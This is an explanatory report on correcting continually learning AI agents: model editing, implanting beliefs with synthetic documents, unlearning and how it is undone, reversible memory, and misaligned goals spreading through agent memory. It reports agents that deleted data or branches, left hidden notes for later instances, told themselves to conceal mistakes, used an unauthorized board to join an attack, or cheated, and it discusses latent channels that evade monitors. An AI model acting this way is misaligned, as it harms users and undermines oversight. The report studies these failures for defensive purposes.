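An agent's memory may need a new correction every day, but early editing methods worked poorly over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT one edit at a time. Both methods increasingly disturbed other facts and eventually damaged the model as a whole. In Yang and colleagues' stricter tests, average success after 1,000 edits was about 10%.

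Newer methods, such as *UltraEdit* (2025), do far better. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement of it called StableEdit. Both methods rescale the signals behind each edit using running averages from all the earlier edits. This keeps the changes small and nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere less. Ma and colleagues found that early edits made later ones more successful. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the new answer after 20,000 edits.

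| Method | Question answering (ZsRE) | Fact checking (FEVER) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 6.4% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 97.9% |

*HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, also reports successful edits after 20,000 changes, while older methods often lost their earliest edits. *UltraEdit* reports stable results after up to 2 million edits, but the stricter test, in which another model judges the answers, was too expensive to run at that scale.

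At least in small models, the main obstacle is therefore now getting the model to apply the consequences of an edit, rather than making long sequences of edits. StableEdit scored only 37.2% with a Mistral model on questions that required combining facts, and 29.9% when Ma and colleagues switched off the rescaling.

An edit can also leave traces that make it reversible. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) broke an edited weight matrix into components and removed the largest, where they expected to find the edit. Without using the original weights or any information about the edit, they restored the original answer in at best 94% of cases with GPT2-XL, 80% with Llama 3 and 63% with Qwen2.5. These were mainly single edits made with ROME, which leave an unusually strong mark. A belief an agent picks up through months of ordinary training may leave no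 such mark.

### Teaching the correction through documents

Editing is faster than training a model on many documents that treat the new fact as true, but training usually produces a more coherent belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of training with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. For each false fact, they trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For example, after training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, and defend its belief against another model.

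Models edited with AlphaEdit seldom used the new fact in related tasks. Models given the fact in a prompt did use it, but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents containing the fact used it and usually defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise found that models give up facts supplied in the prompt more readily under pushback than facts trained into their weights, even when they have been trained to believe such prompts.

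To teach the staging rule, a company could train the model on thousands of invented conversations, manuals and incident reports in which people always ask before wiping the database. This should be easier than teaching a model something false. But a firmly learned rule might be hard to change again when the customer's trial ends in August, so the company should keep the correction in a separate adapter that it can remove. It should also mix ordinary text into the training data, since Slocum and colleagues found that their models otherwise mentioned the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

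### Removing knowledge instead of changing an answer

Northgate Clinic, the customer that wants to be forgotten, needs a different method because its name should be removed without a replacement. Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. The benchmark is a model retrained from scratch without that data.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation of leading unlearning methods, which concluded that most seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. The survey also describes a side effect, in which models give worse answers to ordinary questions that contain the removed terms. An agent that had unlearned its staging permission this way might become worse at every task involving staging.

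Hidden knowledge can return when the model learns something else. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which retraining a model on some of the removed facts also brought back others, recovering more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained specialist knowledge even after training on general-purpose text, and that recovery was stronger when the new data overlapped more with the removed data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this recovery to similar sentence structure in the new and removed text, so the new text doesn't have to be about the same subject.

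This is a serious problem for an agent whose memory module keeps learning, because each week's update might bring back something the company removed the week before. A fair test is to give the unlearned model and a retrained model the same further training, then compare them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for a simpler kind of model that stores facts as a network. With large language models, a suitable retrained model is often unavailable.

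Compression can also undo unlearning. To save memory, companies often round a model's weights to a small number of levels, a process called quantization. With 4 bits per weight, there are only 16 levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.42 to 0.38. Both values round to 0.4, so the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding tends to erase changes smaller than half the distance between levels, and unlearning methods make many such changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

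*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that, in tests on news articles, unlearned models kept an average of about 13% of the original model's knowledge before 4-bit compression and about 54% after it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier result of up to 83%. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods with LoRA adapters and found that 8-bit compression did no harm. At 4 bits, none of the seven combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

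Some newer methods are more robust to compression. With *KUDA* (2026), forgetting largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results. After 4-bit compression, its score for remembered knowledge rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8, on news articles but fell by 5.4 points on books. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making larger changes to fewer weights so that rounding can't erase them. Forgetting that survives compression may not survive further training, so an engineer has to test both.

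The choice of measure matters too. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied 20 measures to 150 unlearned models and found that compression lowered many models' scores on some common measures. An engineer should therefore apply more than one measure to the compressed version that the agent will use.

### Building a memory that can be undone

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by planning for corrections before the agent starts learning. Suppose the coding agent stores what it learns in adapters instead of notes. It learned the staging permission on 4 March, and on 12 June the company wants to remove it.

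| Method | How precise it is | What else the agent loses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the whole adapter | Removes everything the adapter learned | All other learned knowledge and skills | Confirm that the weights match the original model's |
| Keep one adapter per week and discard the one from early March | Removes one week | Everything else from that week, and possibly whatever later adapters built on it | Run the agent with and without that adapter, then test the later ones for the same belief |
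| Restore a checkpoint from 3 March and replay approved data | Can leave out single records | Little, if the records are complete, though retraining may change some behavior | Check the list of training data, then test the new adapter |
| Restore the memory slots that changed on 4 March | Reverses one update, if the slots haven't changed since | Parts of later memories that use the same slots | Compare the slots with their saved values, then test related facts |

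Discarding the adapter is the only one of these that certainly removes everything the agent learned in its weights after deployment. If someone has merged the adapter into the model or compressed the two together, the company needs a saved copy of the original model. Discarding the adapter won't solve the problem if the original model also tends to wipe staging databases without asking.

Training a separate adapter each week reduces the loss. If the agent learned 20 useful things a week for 14 weeks, discarding one adapter loses 20 of them instead of all 280. But if the company trained each new adapter with the earlier ones attached, the April adapter may have learned from the successful wipe that the March permission led to. Training every adapter separately on the original model avoids this dependence, but then the agent can't build on what it learned earlier. Engineers also have to test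 whether the adapters work well together.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Restoring the one from 3 March removes the permission along with everything the agent learned later. The company then retrains the adapter on the data since that date, leaving out the March remark and adding the June correction. It also has to remove or correct any records that repeat the belief, such as the agent's report that the April wipe went well. Deleting the belief from a text memory requires the same search for records, and the agent can relearn the belief from any record the company misses.

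Replay is the most precise of the four methods, but it's slow. If the adapter trains for an hour every night, repeating the 100 nights since 4 March takes about 100 hours on the same hardware. It also requires the company to have kept the training data. To remove the clinic's name, the company would also have to delete the old checkpoints and the original records, because someone could restore the name from them.

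Sparse memory layers might make it easier to correct one belief, because each update changes only a few slots. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* and *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* tested whether this reduces accidental forgetting, not whether someone can undo an update later.

To undo an update, the system would have to save the old values of the slots it changed. Suppose each update changes 500 of a million slots at random, and 1,000 more updates follow the March update. About 39% of the slots it changed will then have changed again (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Restoring the old values of those slots would damage later memories, but leaving them alone might preserve part of the permission. Later facts about databases would probably overlap more with the March update, and those are the facts the engineer most wants to keep.

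For the staging permission, replay from the March checkpoint is probably the best choice if the company has the data. Until the replay finishes, the company can detach the adapter or block the agent from wiping any database. Telling the agent in its prompt to ask before wiping one would also help, but a colleague who insists that staging is disposable might persuade it not to ask.

Whichever method the company chooses, the engineer should test the corrected agent as for a written note, with many different wordings of the June request. If the agent never wipes the database without asking in 300 runs, the true rate for such requests is probably below 1%. The engineer should also test harmless tasks for which the agent shouldn't have to ask, such as reading a table, and repeat all the tests after the next few updates in case further training restores the permission.

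## Does legible memory help keep an agent's goals stable?

An agent can wrongly believe that it may wipe the staging database and still have the goals its developers tested. But its goals, the outcomes its actions consistently work towards, can also change. Suppose the coding agent saves three notes over six months: the team values speed, a request for confirmation delayed a release, and a manager was pleased when it finished a job without asking questions. In September it condenses them into "Finish the work without interrupting people". Nobody gave the agent this rule, but it affects every task the agent does.

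### The argument for readable updates

Developers normally train a model, test it and release it with fixed weights, so no later training can undo the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the LessWrong sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", calls this a last-mover advantage and warns that safety training will lose it in agents that keep learning.

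The post describes three ways an agent's goals might change after release. The agent may adapt to whatever its job rewards, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. It may reflect on its values and replace several specific ones with a simpler, broader one, as in the September note. Its goals may also spread to other instances (separate running copies of the same model) that share its memory.

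How dangerous this is depends partly on whether the agent's updates are unbounded and whether they are inscrutable. Unbounded updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. Inscrutable updates are ones where people can't read what changed. Both properties are matters of degree, and they can occur separately. An adapter too small to change the agent much is bounded but inscrutable, while months of nightly training on all the weights would be both unbounded and inscrutable.

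If the weights stay fixed and the agent learns only by writing notes, an engineer can read a note, delete it and test the agent again. Deleting all the notes restores the model that passed the original tests. Software can also check each note before storing it, which is easier than checking everything the agent saw. If the weights change, the engineer can return to an old checkpoint but usually can't see what the agent learned or remove only the harmful part.

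*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the sequence, therefore favours agents like Claude Code, whose written notes people can edit or undo. These notes protect an agent's goals only if a change in those goals appears in text that somebody checks, the checker recognizes the change, and deleting the text reverses it.

### Why some goals may spread

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen gives a reason to expect dangerous goals to spread. An instance that wants some long-term outcome has a reason to make later instances want it too, because they can help bring it about. An instance that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. Long-term goals could therefore become common in a shared memory even if they rarely arise.

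For example, suppose one session in 10,000 writes a note promoting such a goal, and every later session reads it and adopts the goal. A developer who tested 1,000 sessions before release would have about a 10% chance of seeing such a note (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). At 100 sessions a day, the first note would appear after about 100 days on average, and every session after that would have the goal.

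Developers could build a large artificial memory for their tests, but Mallen doubts it could reproduce months of real cause and effect. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a proposal to run agents through long series of sessions before release and train models to predict how the agents will change. But small differences at the start might lead to very different behavior later, so good results in a few series wouldn't rule out bad ones in others.

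A comment on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* replies to Mallen's argument by predicting that selection among text memories will be "less intense and more benign" than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. If so, a model that finished training without dangerous goals would be less likely to acquire them from its notes.

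In his 2025 post, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. In a later Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he cites Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He regards this as a character trait that spread through the internet during deployment. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* attributes the episode to Grok's exposure to large amounts of toxic material on the platform. On either account, the trait spread through public posts, not a private memory. The case supports the claim that an AI's character can change after release, but it provides little evidence about whether long-term goals spread more readily than others.

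Other cases are closer to agent memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version of Claude Opus 4 that left hidden notes for future instances, and OpenAI models whose summaries of their own work included instructions to conceal mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorized message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Import AI (2026) reports a smaller case at Google DeepMind, where cheating spread suddenly among 100 agents working on mathematics problems and some of the others tried to counter it.

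Anderson cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the OpenAI agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, which may have made them easier to influence. Their shared goal, passing their evaluation, also remained modest. So while bad behavior has spread between agents in practice, the argument that ambitious goals are especially prone to spread is still mainly theoretical.

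Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct what had happened because the messages were readable. But there were more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 of computing credits, and relied mostly on AI agents to read the material. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

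### Experiments with inherited goals

Das and colleagues tested whether one session can pass a harmful goal to another through text memory. In the first session, they prompted the model with a goal it couldn't yet act on, for instance because it lacked permission to delete files. In the second, the model had the first session's memory and the missing permission, but a neutral prompt and an unrelated task. In one scenario, the model came to regard a folder of wiki pages as a security risk in the first session, and in the second it deleted the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

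When the first prompt stated the goal explicitly, the agent carried it out in the second session in 58% of runs, compared with 18% when the prompt described only the agent's values. These averages cover ten models and 20 scenarios. With explicit goals, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When both sessions had neutral prompts, no model pursued the harmful goal. The second session's behavior evidently depended on what it inherited, so removing every copy of the harmful note should have prevented the harmful behavior. This is good evidence that people can reverse a change in an agent's goals when the change is stored only in text.

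Finding the note was harder. Das and colleagues compared two defenses on 156 combinations of model and scenario.

| Defense | Runs in which the second session carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Another model checks each note before the system stores it | 34% |
| No memory tool, but ordinary files remain between sessions | 11% |

The checker, Claude Opus 4.8, saw only the text of each note. In a comparison that covered more runs, it reduced success from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for goals whose harm depended on the situation. Notes about situational goals could look like ordinary policies or lessons. A checker would also struggle to judge "Finish the work without interrupting people" from the text alone, because the rule is sensible for formatting code but dangerous for deleting data. Das and colleagues suggest checking instead, just before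 the agent acts, whether the action makes sense for the current task.

Without a memory tool, the agents saved the goal in ordinary files about as often as they had saved it in memory with the tool. Fewer runs succeeded, mainly because the later session often didn't open the file. An engineer who checks only the official memory folder could miss a goal saved elsewhere.

Readable notes also gave the agent a chance to question an inherited goal in later sessions. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first and the last. The memory grew substantially in eight of these tests, and in five of those eight the goal was still almost fully effective at the end. In two of the other three, the agent identified the inherited instruction as suspicious during a later session, and in one of those two it added a warning to the memory that stopped the behavior. People might also notice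 the problem, because the agent attempted the harmful action in the second session in 32% of runs even when the conditions for it were wrong.

Das and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce this effect, so their figures show that it can happen but don't measure how often it happens. They also created the harmful goals with prompts, and goals that a model acquires in training may spread differently.

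*Mind Viruses* tested ideas that spread by persuasion. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one was instructed to convert the others to an ideology. Harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. *Mind Viruses* concludes that the risk is real but currently limited.

The researchers measured conversion by reading each agent's memory file. They also tried judging the full transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but both were noisier. This suggests that a memory file can be a good place to look for changed goals, although the study would have missed any agent that adopted an idea without recording it.

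### When no single note looks wrong

An agent's behavior can also worsen even if nobody gives it a bad goal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent condensed its earlier work into written strategies. With these in its context, it refused harmful requests 45% less often, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. Its weights hadn't changed, so deleting the strategies should restore the original behavior. But a reviewer might see them as ordinary programming advice and have no reason to delete them.

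Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem with notes about users. For example, a note that a user prefers to save money could change the tool settings an agent chose in a task where cost shouldn't matter. In all eight models tested, such notes led to worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes. Warnings in the prompt and filters for irrelevant notes didn't fully solve the problem.

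A slow change is even harder to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any step. It cites simulations in which behavior diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. An agent that handles 50 interactions a day would reach 1,000 in 20 days.

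Gradual change is easier to detect by comparing the agent with its original version than with last week's. Suppose the agent at first asks before deleting data in 95% of test runs, and this rate falls by one percentage point a week. With 100 runs a week, the margin of error for comparing consecutive weeks is about six points, so the weekly change is too small to detect. After 20 weeks the rate is 75%, which is 20 points below the original. The margin of error for that comparison is about ten points, so the change is clear.

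Text memory makes this comparison easy, because only the notes have changed. An engineer can then remove groups of notes to find which ones cause the difference. *DriftGuard* (2026) automates this kind of search and runs the test replays away from the live agent. The paper argues that existing safety detectors largely miss failures that originate in memory.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger harmful changes, whereas damage from repeated training builds up gradually. A change triggered by one incident may be easier to find, because the version history may contain the entry where it began.

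### Text is easy to copy

Storing memory as text lets engineers restore old notes, but it also lets agents copy them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a scenario by Egg Syntax in which agents copy the files that define their personality and use them to start new agents. This would be much easier than stealing a model's weights, so text-based learning may be more dangerous than learning in weights in this respect.

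Notes can also work in models other than the one that wrote them, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained for. In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, an agent can destroy a colleague's branch, a separate line of work on the code. GPT-5.6 Sol destroyed the branch in 2 of 8 runs when it had written the inherited memory itself, and in all 8 when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. A company that replaces its model but keeps the old notes can therefore pass on a problem that the new model would have created less often with its own notes.

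The greater concern in the LessWrong post is nevertheless opaque memories that many instances share. That seems right for agents inside one company, where engineers who find one copy of a harmful instruction can search every folder for others. The search is less useful if agents have reworded the instruction or copied it to computers the company doesn't control. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* similarly argues that bad behavior has to pass through observable channels such as files and messages, but that companies don't monitor all of them, partly because of cost and privacy.

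Mallen suggests separate memories and periodic resets. If 1,000 agents share one memory, a harmful note can reach all of them. If they are split evenly among ten memories, the note can directly reach only 100 agents, but so few would also receive a useful lesson. Resetting a text memory loses less useful information than resetting learned weights, because engineers can check the old notes and restore the useful ones.

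### The pressure towards opaque memory

Legible memory can't help if developers stop using it, and Mallen warns that it "may be uncompetitive". The same competitive pressure affects communication between agents. Agents normally pass work to each other as text, but a method called LatentMAS passes internal vectors directly. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* describes the method as faster, more accurate and cheaper than text, and predicts that leading companies will almost certainly adopt it if the gains are as large as reported.

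The vectors could carry a harmful plan from one agent to the next without a readable trace. The essay's author knew of no studies of how such information changes over very long series of exchanges. It might become more harmful, less harmful or unstable. If a system saved the vectors for later sessions, they would become latent memory, and a reviewer of the written notes would miss them.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that text will be enough for most learning on the job. An agent can keep short notes in its context window and put longer documentation in files. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the agent needs half of them for its work. If it finishes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the other half lasts 50 days:

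500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50

By then a better model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them. The essay describes 1,000 tokens per task as a pessimistic assumption, since many notes could just point to a file. It also proposes training models to write more useful notes, with a penalty for length, but adds that this could make the notes dense and hard to read. The agent's memory could then become less legible even if it is all text.

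Steven Byrnes, whom the LessWrong sequence quotes, disagrees about the hardest tasks. He doubts that language models can invent entire new fields and keep building on them. If they can, he thinks they will have to change their weights, because a context window can't replace centuries of interrelated knowledge. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* replies that an AI able to do an ordinary office job may not need this kind of learning. It also reports that a method for writing lessons into a prompt doesn't yet perform as well as training the weights.

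These views are compatible if text is enough for office work but some research requires weight updates. The sequence suggests that companies might use unbounded agents mainly inside their own laboratories and release only tested snapshots. This would protect customers, but the least legible agents would do some of the most important work. Competition from openly available models could push companies to release unbounded agents more widely.

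Early adoption of text could reduce the pressure to use opaque memory. Once developers have built tools to search, share and debug written notes, an opaque memory has to perform much better to be worth switching to. Most agent products already use text, so this advantage exists now, but a large enough performance gain could outweigh it.

### What developers have said

Mallen reviewed what several companies had published about their models' risks. He found that Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment, but that Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 and Meta's for Muse Spark did not.

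Anthropic considered the risk low mainly because Mythos wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Mallen largely agreed but expected this reason to stop applying soon. He also criticized the report for leaving the problem out of its overall risk assessment. According to Anderson, Anthropic's August 2026 report acknowledges that a model may become misaligned only in certain contexts, but underestimates the chance that many agents will fail together.

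OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and began monitoring the model's actions over whole tasks before restoring limited access. Such monitoring can reveal a change of goals whatever the memory's format, but an engineer still has to examine the memory to find out whether the change came from there and will return in the next session.

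Even readable records are of little use to people who don't know they exist. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a little-used public wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which they couldn't have done with notes on a company's private servers.
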